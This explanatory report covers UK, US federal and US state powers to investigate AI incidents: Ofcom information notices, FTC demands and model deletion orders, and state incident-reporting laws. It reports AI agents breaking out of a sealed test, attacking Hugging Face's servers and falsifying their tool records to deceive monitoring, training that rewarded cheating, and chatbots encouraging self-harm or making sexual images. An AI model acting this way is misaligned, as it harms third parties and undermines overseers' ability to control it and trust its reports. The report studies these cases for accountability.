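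4. The training examples and scoring rules from that last round that deal with self-harm, or that reward the model for agreeing with users.
5. The name of a senior manager responsible for the reply.

Under section 102, Ofcom would also have to explain in the notice why it wants the information, set a deadline and warn of the consequences of not complying. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice before a remote viewing.

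The test would provide most of the evidence about the cause. If the model encouraged self-harm about as often without the character's instructions, the person who wrote them would probably not be responsible. If the earlier version rarely encouraged self-harm, the cause would probably lie in the last round of training, and the fourth item might show what it was.

The owner would find it hard to resist the first two demands. It might answer the third by saying it had deleted the earlier version. It could call the scoring rules a trade secret, but commercial secrecy, unlike legal privilege, is not a ground for refusing an information notice. Ofcom would have little reason to demand a copy of the weights, because the owner could run every test on its own machines. If Ofcom suspected the owner had rigged the test, it could appoint a skilled person.

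If both versions behaved badly, Ofcom would have to look at the underlying model. It could ask the larger developer, in a separate notice, how the company had trained and tested the model on conversations about self-harm.

If a coroner investigating a child's death asks Ofcom for help, section 101 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand details of what the child saw and how it reached them, "including the role of algorithms or particular functionalities". Ofcom can also order a company to preserve such data.

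### Which chatbots the Act covers

The example falls within the Act, but many chatbots do not. The Act regulates user-to-user services, where one user can encounter what another has posted, and search services, which search more than one website or database. It also regulates services that publish pornography.

In November 2024, Ofcom first explained in detail how it thought existing law applied to chatbots. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of the same service, Character.AI, had made chatbots that imitated two dead British girls. In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Ofcom told companies that a site where users share chatbots they have made is a user-to-user service, and that AI-generated text and images shared there count as user content.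 It also said that tools that search several websites are search services, and that tools that produce pornography must check users' ages. The letter created no new duties.

A chatbot therefore falls outside the Act, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025), if it lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. An app in which a teenager talks to one fixed character could easily meet all three conditions.

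The largest general chatbots are harder to classify. A chatbot that searches the web is a search service at least when it searches, but its developer could argue that an answer drawn only from what the model learned in training is not a search result. If so, the answers most relevant to an inquiry into training would not be covered. The age-check duty is clearer but narrower. Ofcom relied on it when it opened an investigation of Novi, an AI companion service (GRC Report, *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*). Information about age checks would reveal little about how the company trained its model.

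### The investigation of X over Grok

Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X on 12 January 2026, after people used the Grok chatbot's account on X to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. The European Commission opened its own case the same month. X is clearly a user-to-user service, but Ofcom accepted from the start that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok app and website.

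In February, Ofcom reported that it was still sending X legally binding requests for information. Researchers also tested X and Grok from outside in February and March, using Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such a test needs no cooperation from the company and can show how often a chatbot complies with a bad request, but it cannot separate the effects of training from those of hidden instructions or filters.

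By 14 October Ofcom had used its formal powers to gather what it called an extensive amount of information. Its questions were about how X ran the platform, namely how it assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report that content and how moderators responded to the reports. Ofcom's public updates do not mention weights, training data or why Grok would digitally undress people on request, although some of the requests for information may have covered them. Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, and had not yet issued a provisional decision.

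Ofcom could probably have sent an information notice to Grok's developer, then called xAI, as a third party with information relevant to X's compliance. It has not disclosed whether it did. A company can receive such a notice even if the Act's duties do not apply to it. Digital Policy Alert's summary of Ofcom's February position, that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, is therefore right about investigating the standalone app but not about information notices.

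Ofcom also obtained changes to Grok that it may have had no power to order. After discussions with Ofcom, the developer, now called SpaceXAI, restricted the standalone Grok's ability to make revealing images of real people. It later blocked UK users from generating pornography with the service and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion characters. Changing how Grok behaves is much less sensitive than revealing how it was trained, so these changes do not suggest that informal pressure would produce training records.

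### The government's plans, and whether they are in force

The Grok affair persuaded ministers to close the gap. In February 2026 the government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, and at the end of April two new Acts gave ministers powers to change the regime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains that ministers still have to make regulations before anything changes for chatbot companies. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 adds section 214A, which lets ministers restrict children's access to particular internet services or features (*Online safety etc*, the relevant part of that Act).

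The new duties were almost certainly not in force in early December 2026. On 24 November, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described them as duties the government "plans", and noted that some chatbots remained outside the regime. The government also intends to keep under-18s away from sexualised chatbots and to require breaks for children using any chatbot.

The duties on illegal content have no firm date. Under the children's Act, ministers must put the first regulations before Parliament within 12 months of a progress statement, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. They published that statement in June 2026. They can take six more months if they explain the delay, and they could meet the deadline with regulations unrelated to chatbots. The regulations due by the end of 2026 are for a ban on social media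 for under-16s. Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible, promised in September to have a broader package in place within a year, according to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026).

Ofcom's powers will depend on the wording of the regulations as well as the date. If the regulations impose duties on chatbot providers but don't change the definition of a regulated service, Ofcom might be able to send providers information notices but not interview their staff, inspect their offices or commission a skilled person's report. Ministers could avoid this, because the power lets them amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reported criticism of that breadth while the bill was before Parliament. Amending the Act by regulation involves much less scrutiny than passing a new bill.

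The Crime and Policing Act may give police a separate way to obtain evidence. It creates offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which apply to companies as well as individuals (Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026)). The model would itself be evidence of such an offence, so police with a search warrant would have a strong reason to seize its weights.

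### Loss of control in a laboratory

None of these changes would let Ofcom investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs (Woodhouse, 2026), summarises the Act's purpose as protecting people from illegal content and children from harmful content. The new power over AI-generated content has the same focus. A research model in a sealed test has no public users, and when its agents break into another company's servers, the harm comes from what they do to those computers, not from anything a user reads or sees.

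Police could investigate the intrusion under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and the UK's AI Security Institute could ask to examine the model, though the developer would be free to refuse. Ofcom could become involved later if the developer released a chatbot trained in the same way and it harmed its users. Ofcom could then use an ordinary information notice to demand records of the laboratory incident, which might show what the developer knew when it assessed the chatbot's risks.

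## The US Federal Trade Commission's demands and model deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, objects, written answers and sworn testimony from almost any company in the country, including most of the leading AI developers. It has used these powers on OpenAI at least four times since 2023. It can also order a company to destroy a model built on data the company obtained unlawfully. Such an order can defeat the commission's own demands for information in an inquiry into training, because nobody can test the model once it is destroyed.

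### How a civil investigative demand works

Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the agency send a civil investigative demand to anyone it has reason to believe holds material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice, or to a breach of competition law. The commissioners must first pass a resolution authorising the investigation. One commissioner must then sign each demand and cannot legally delegate this task. The FTC's November 2023 resolution on AI products and services lasts ten years and would be enough to authorise demands to AI developers, but the agency has not disclosed which resolution it relied on in 2026.

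Each demand must state the suspected conduct and the law it may have broken. It must also describe each class of material clearly enough for the company to identify it. This is hard in an inquiry into training, because outsiders rarely know what a developer's checkpoints and environments are called, or how many there are. The FTC could first demand a list and then send a second demand for particular items.

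Someone at the company who knows the facts must swear that it has produced all the required material in its possession. If the FTC wants testimony, its investigator questions the witness under oath in a closed room, with the witness's lawyer present. The FTC could, for example, question the engineers who wrote a scoring rule. Section 20 provides only for testimony to the agency, although CBS News wrote that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress. A witness can refuse to answer on grounds such as self-incrimination, but an immunity order can override that refusal.

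A company that objects must first discuss the demand with FTC staff. It can then petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. The petition is due within 20 days or by the deadline for answering the demand, whichever comes first, unless an investigator allows longer. Filing it pauses the deadline for answering only for the parts the company contests. The FTC's rules, revised to tighten the deadlines for these rulings (Federal Register, 2012), give the commissioners 40 days to decide. Petitions normally go on the public record, so outsiders would probably find out if a developer challenged a demand for its weights this way.

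The commissioners seldom overrule their own agency when a company asks them to. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the company can raise its constitutional objections there. It risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's final order.

The FTC must appoint a custodian for the material it receives. The material is exempt from public-records requests, and the FTC generally cannot show it to outsiders without the company's consent. But the FTC can give the material, including any training records, to Congress and to other law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential.

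### Study orders under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the Act lets the FTC order companies to file written reports about their business, conduct and practices. The agency uses it to study whole industries and does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The commissioners vote on the orders, and recipients can petition to narrow or cancel them, much as they can with a civil investigative demand. A company that ignores an order faces a daily penalty of a few hundred dollars, which is negligible for a large developer, so a court order again matters more than the penalty.

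The FTC issued 6(b) orders to nine companies on 28 October 2026, asking how they use personal data to set prices and pay. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) reports that both sitting commissioners voted in favour. The companies had to confer with FTC staff within 14 days and answer within 45. The orders define "document" to include employees' exchanges with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the agency can evidently draft definitions that cover new kinds of record.

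The FTC could use a study order to ask every frontier developer how often its training had rewarded cheating and how the developer found out. That would suit an inquiry into whether a problem was common across the industry. It would be a poor way to investigate one company's incident, because the U.S. Code requires the FTC to use civil investigative demands when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. For the same reason, the FTC could not use an access order, which lets staff examine and copy a company's documents.

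### Whether weights, datasets and logs fall within the definitions

Section 20 covers "documentary material" and "tangible things". The U.S. Code defines documentary material to include any "book, record, report, memorandum, paper, communication, tabulation, chart, or other document". It does not define "tangible things", a term Congress added in 1994.

Logs are records in the ordinary sense, so the FTC should have little trouble getting relevant ones. Datasets are almost as clear a case. The FTC's rules extend documentary material to electronically stored information, including "data or data compilations stored in any electronic medium" from which someone can obtain information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A training corpus is a compilation of data, and so is a file of attempts and scores from reinforcement learning.

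Model weights very probably count too. They are data in an electronic medium, and even without the FTC's rules, a table of numbers is arguably a "tabulation". A developer could reply that people read every item on the statute's list, while weights are part of a working machine. It could also argue that an agency's rule cannot widen an Act of Congress, and since 2024 US courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies. But the definition begins with "includes", so the list is not complete, and courts have long treated computer files as documents.

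"Tangible things" is a weaker basis for demanding weights. A file is not tangible, although the drive that holds it is. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The FTC could ask for the drive, but this looks like a way around the definition of documentary material, and the agency has little need to do so.

Whether weights are classed as tangible things or documents affects their security. A company must submit tangible things to the FTC, whose custodian takes physical possession of them, but it normally makes documents available for inspection and copying at its own principal place of business. The FTC would do better to treat weights as documents, because it could then agree to inspect them on the developer's premises and would not have to protect a copy from theft.

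Officials would learn little from inspecting a model's weights if they could only look at the numbers. The FTC could argue that the developer must run the model for them, because the rule on electronic information calls for a company to translate data into a "reasonably usable form" where necessary, and weights are usable only in a running model. The developer would answer that translation means converting a file into a readable format, which is the more natural reading. No court is known to have decided the question.

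The FTC also has no clear power to order new experiments. It can demand "written reports", which might include a report on 3,000 test runs, but the person who certifies the answers swears only to information that the company already possesses, controls or knows. Ofcom's power to make a company "obtain or generate" information is much clearer. To compare checkpoints, the FTC would probably need the developer's agreement, or copies of the weights and the hardware to run them.

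### The orders and demands from 2023 to 2025

The FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand in 2023, and the *Washington Post* published the 20-page text that July. The agency was investigating how OpenAI handled personal data and how ChatGPT's false statements might harm people's reputations. It asked OpenAI to describe its training data, where that data came from and how the company used human feedback to refine its models. It also asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

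These questions covered training in some detail and show that the FTC can connect training to consumer protection. But the FTC asked for descriptions, not the data itself. It has not announced any case against OpenAI as a result.

In January 2024 the FTC sent study orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the large cloud companies' investments in AI developers. The staff report, published a year later, focused on competition and described which rights each partner held, who had to buy computing power from whom, and what sensitive technical information the partners shared. It is relevant here mainly because it suggests that cloud companies could be another source of records. A civil investigative demand covers whatever its recipient has in its "possession, custody, or control", so the FTC could send one to a cloud company that holds a developer's files.

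The study orders of September 2025 dealt more directly with how models behave. The FTC sent them to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to study chatbots that act as companions, especially to children and teenagers. It asked how the companies produced the chatbots' replies, approved characters, made money from users' attention and tested for harm before and after release. Test results could show that a company knew its chatbot encouraged dependence. Tracing that tendency to a stage of training would take further records, which the published description of the orders does not mention.

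### The investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, whereas *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) traces it to incidents that companies had reported since July. The investigation may have started over something else and later expanded to include those incidents.

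The FTC has confirmed that it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Most of what the public knows about their contents comes from one unnamed person who spoke to the news site Axios. According to that person, each demand is more than 50 pages long and seeks documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cited the same person as saying that the FTC plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later.

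On 26 October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had carried out the first plan, demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not name, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). In its filing for a stock-market listing, made public the same day, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae.

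The planned demand to METR is less certain. An FTC official told Reuters that the investigation included METR, and Axios's source expected demands to third parties but did not name any. Together, these reports make it reasonable to expect that METR will receive one, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it has. As a nonprofit, METR may be beyond the FTC's power to sue, but it could still receive a demand because section 20 covers any "person", including associations and other legal entities.

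If METR kept copies of the transcripts and messages that OpenAI showed it, the FTC could demand them and compare them with what OpenAI produced. The FTC could also obtain METR's unpublished notes on the parts of the logs that METR's investigators found hard to explain. But such a demand could hinder later investigations, since a developer may share less with an outside evaluator if it expects a law-enforcement agency to obtain the evaluator's files.

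The FTC is not publicly known to have requested model weights, checkpoints or reinforcement-learning environments in any demand or study order. The 2026 demands are confidential and, at 50 pages, long enough to include such a request, so the lack of any report is only weak evidence that the FTC did not request them. The agency may also struggle to get ordinary documents. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with material it had already made public, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

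### Why the FTC's questions follow promises and injuries

To investigate an AI incident, the FTC needs a theory of how the company broke the law, and public interest in the cause is not enough. In consumer protection, that theory is normally deception or unfairness.

A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. If the FTC pursued a similar case, it would need to know what controls existed and what OpenAI's staff knew about earlier escapes. Emails and incident reports could prove that case. The scoring rules that may have taught the agents to cheat would add little, because OpenAI's assurances would be just as false if the agents had learned to cheat from ordinary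 internet text.

An unfairness claim gives the FTC a better reason to ask about training. The agency must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If the FTC alleged that rewarding cheating in training was the unfair practice, it would have to connect the rewards to the injury, and the training environments would become central evidence. It would also have to identify injured consumers. Because Hugging Face is a company, the FTC might rely on harm to Hugging Face's customers, or argue that a business can be a consumer, as it has in cases about fraud against small firms.

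However, the FTC will usually have a theory that is easier to prove. It could allege that OpenAI ran hacking tests in an environment that leaked, and win without learning why the agents attacked anyone. Its lawyers would have little reason to spend a year examining checkpoints. The chairman's public remarks also suggest this approach. Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that log reviews showed AI systems following their instructions and not acting on their own, Infobae reports. OpenAI found that no human had directed its agents to attack Hugging Face. Both statements can be true if the agents were pursuing a task that someone had set, but Ferguson's account doesn't explain why they chose to pursue it that way.

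A developer's advertising can widen the inquiry. If the developer tells customers that it trained a model to refuse requests for hacking, the truth of that claim depends on how it trained the model, so the FTC can demand the training records. A company that says nothing about training exposes fewer records. Courts interpret relevance broadly when they enforce an agency's demands, so the FTC could probably obtain selected training records under either theory if it wanted them and explained how they were relevant.

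### Model deletion orders

A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy both unlawfully obtained data and the model built with it. The order is meant to stop the company from benefiting from data it had no right to use. If the company deleted only the data, it would still have a model trained on that data.

| Company and year | What it had to destroy | Legal basis |
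|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data, and any algorithms or equations that originated in it | Deception |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, face data it had created without consent, and models built with users' biometric data | Deception |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Data collected unlawfully from children under 13, and models built with it | Children's privacy law |
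| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face images from its shops, and data, models and algorithms derived from them | Unfairness, and breach of an earlier FTC order |

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, collected the data through a personality quiz that falsely told Facebook users it would not take their names or other identifying information. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, misled users about when it applied facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight and collected their data without proper notice or parental consent. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty.

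Rite Aid's case was different because the FTC objected mainly to how the technology worked. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused customers whom the system had wrongly matched. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable care to prevent this. The order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to tell third parties to delete the material they had received. On this reasoning, the FTC could seek a model's deletion because the model was dangerous, even if the developer had obtained all the training data lawfully.

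No court has fully tested whether the FTC can force an unwilling developer to destroy a valuable model. Of the companies subject to the four orders, Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case and the others settled. The wording of the orders also suits small, specialised models better than large ones. Everalbum had to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric data. The same wording could require a frontier developer to destroy years of work because of one batch of unlawfully collected chats. A narrower order might let the developer return to a checkpoint saved before it used that batch, if it still had one.

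The FTC can check compliance only partly. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, and the agency's orders usually let it demand further reports and records. A company that breaks an order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. But a sworn statement cannot prove that no copy exists on a backup drive or a contractor's server. Deletion logs from the cloud provider and a list of every model derived from the original would help. If the developer secretly kept a copy and sold access to it, a tester might recognise its answers, but a copy used only inside the company would be very hard to find.

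### Deleting a model without destroying the evidence

A deletion order destroys the evidence needed to investigate how training affected a model. If a developer had trained a chatbot on children's private messages without consent, an order like Everalbum's would require the developer to destroy the messages and the model within about three months. A year later, a coroner or another regulator might ask whether training on those messages had led the chatbot to encourage self-harm. The conversation logs might survive, but investigators could no longer test the model or its checkpoints.

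The Cambridge Analytica case avoided the worst of this problem by chance. The UK's data protection authority had seized computers and servers from the company's London offices in 2018, more than a year before the FTC's order, and could study them for its own investigation. Some FTC orders now let a company keep data that a government agency requests or that the law requires it to keep. Another agency can use this exception only if it knows about the records and asks in time.

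The FTC could draft an order that separates ending a model's use from destroying the last copy:

1. The developer stops using, selling and training the model at once, and deletes working copies.
2. Before deleting anything else, it lists the weights, checkpoints, datasets, environments, scoring rules and training logs, with a digital fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
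3. An independent custodian keeps one encrypted copy offline, with the software needed to run it. The developer cannot open the copy alone.
4. Investigators may use the copy only with a court's permission, for a stated inquiry, on machines without an internet connection.
5. The custodian destroys the copy after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless a court extends it for an open investigation.

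The developer would lose the commercial benefit immediately, which is the main purpose of the remedy. It would probably have to pay for storage, but storing a few dozen checkpoints costs very little compared with training them.

Privacy is the more serious objection. The children in the example would have good reason to want their messages deleted, and a custodian can suffer a breach. The order could therefore treat the messages differently from the weights. The custodian might keep only the messages that a search links to the suspected behaviour, with names removed, and destroy the rest on the original schedule. This would weaken a later inquiry, because nobody can be sure in advance which messages mattered. It might also leave some private information in the weights, because the model may have memorised some of the messages. The FTC would have to decide in each case whether a possible investigation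 justified keeping the messages.

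## What US state incident-reporting laws put in a regulator's hands

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious incidents to the state. The developer writes a short account of the incident for officials, but none of the three laws gives them a right to the related weights, training data or logs. To get those, a state has to rely on its attorney general's older powers to investigate lawbreaking.

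### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer counts as "large" and has further duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

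SB 53's definition of a covered model includes models that the developer has not released. If the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was large enough, the law covered it, and California avoids the argument over unreleased models that the European Commission faces.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
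- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

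The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that the bill's supporters made to earlier drafts to meet opponents' concerns. The supporters limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, dropped independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model.

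A few sentences could satisfy this reporting requirement. A developer might write that on a certain date its agents deceived the monitoring software during a test and broke into another company's servers. It would not have to identify the checkpoint, attach a transcript or mention that training had rewarded similar conduct. If it found the cause a month later, it could amend the report but would not have to.

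Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure portal where developers submit both kinds of document and the public can report incidents. The summaries could give officials early warning about a model that nobody outside the company has seen, but they cover only the assessments a company has made, so they would omit any danger it never tested for.

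California's public-records law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries, although Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Cal OES must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. CalMatters pointed out that anonymising the information will prevent the public from learning which models were involved. The state's listing, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first report's due date.

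Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws define a critical safety incident the same way, but New York's deadline for reporting one is much shorter, at 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a marked departure from California's approach.

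In the New York amendment, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it in January, the 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. California's deadline starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, which leaves the developer more room to argue that discovery happens only when its internal investigation ends.

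A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The Act gives the office broad power to make rules but little power to enforce them itself, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's enforcement powers as broad too. The office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. If a developer fails to report an incident, a penalty requires a lawsuit by the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

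The rulemaking power could be more useful to an investigator than anything in SB 53. The office may consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". A literal reading would let the office demand a causal analysis after an incident, perhaps with a list of the relevant checkpoints and extracts from the logs. But the comma after "information" may be a mistake, and the drafters may have meant plans for *sharing* information after an incident, which would be far less useful. Since the list of examples is not exhaustive, the office could argue for the broader power on either reading.

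Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It was the third state to impose such duties and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer must send its incident report within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, the official who can sue.

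| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | The same | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk to life | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | As in New York |
| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, whether linked to internal use | The same | The same |
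| Follow-up power in the Act | None | Rules may require more information after an incident | Officials may request the audit report, with redactions |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### What an Illinois auditor may see

The audits begin on 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Akerman, another law firm, notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether a developer is following its safety framework, the document it publishes to explain how it manages catastrophic risk.

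Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

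What is "reasonably necessary" depends on what the auditor has to check, mainly whether the developer has a compliant framework and follows it. If the developer promises in its framework to trace every serious incident to its cause, the auditor can reasonably ask for the training records that show it did so. If the developer promises only to "respond" to incidents, emails and meeting notes may be enough. Because the developer writes its own framework, it partly decides what the auditor can demand. Raw training data and weights would rarely be necessary under either wording.

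State officials get less than the auditor does. The developer must send them a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report, and any copy they request later is also redacted. Yet the Act also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that officials obtain from public-records requests. Its drafters evidently expected officials to get some of these another way, most likely by subpoena.

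California has also considered outside checks on AI developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither version would have entitled officials to the developers' underlying records. A register of auditors would also do little to help investigations of frontier developers as long as SB 53 does not require audits.

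### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident

Three of SB 53's four incident categories clearly do not fit the attack. Nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and for loss of control. The category for catastrophic harm covers cyberattacks carried out without human direction, as this one was, but no public account suggests damage anywhere near the Act's $1 billion threshold.

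The fourth category requires no injury or damage, so whether OpenAI had to report depends on how a court would read its wording.

The first question is whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. Breaking out of a sealed environment subverts a developer's controls, but a model can exploit a software flaw without deceiving anyone. METR's finding that agents had falsified some of their recorded tool activity is better evidence of deception, though a court might decide that such minor attempts are not enough.

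The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI. It covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's own controls. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with safeguards off naturally leads to attempts to defeat controls, but a test can provoke behaviour it was not designed to elicit.

OpenAI's best argument is that the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A regulator would point out that about 700 agents had joined an attack on a real company. OpenAI could answer that falsified tool records contributed little to the attack, and that the attack came nowhere near killing 50 people. Given these doubts, OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report, although a cautious lawyer would have advised it to. If the 15 days began when OpenAI learned of the attack, roughly a week after it happened, they ended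 in early August.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, concluded more firmly that the law did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to covering it. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously other than at a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

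Nobody has publicly established whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Reports are confidential, so the lack of a published one is weak evidence that none exists. The annual report due in January may count the incident in its totals, but without a name.

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could defeat another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. Such monitoring would create more of the records an investigator needs, but the published request does not propose giving officials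 access to them.

### What an official can demand after reading a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives from developers. SB 53 gives the agency no power to demand transcripts, question engineers or test the model, even if a report is vague. It can send the report to the attorney general, who can investigate.

California's attorney general can use a general investigative power to demand material from AI developers. Section 11181 of the state's Government Code lets department heads, including the attorney general, subpoena documents, "tangible things" and testimony, and send companies written questions. The investigation must concern a matter within the department's authority, the material must be reasonably relevant, and the demand must be definite enough to follow. If a company refuses, the attorney general can ask a state court to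 order compliance. Officials who improperly reveal a company's confidential business information commit a crime.

The section also covers any "writing" as California's Evidence Code defines it, which includes any form of communication or representation in letters, words, pictures, sounds or symbols, however it is stored. Logs, training text and the code of a reinforcement-learning environment fit easily. Weights are numbers in a file, so the attorney general has a good argument that they are symbols too. A developer could reply that weights neither communicate nor represent anything to a reader. No court is known to have ruled on this.

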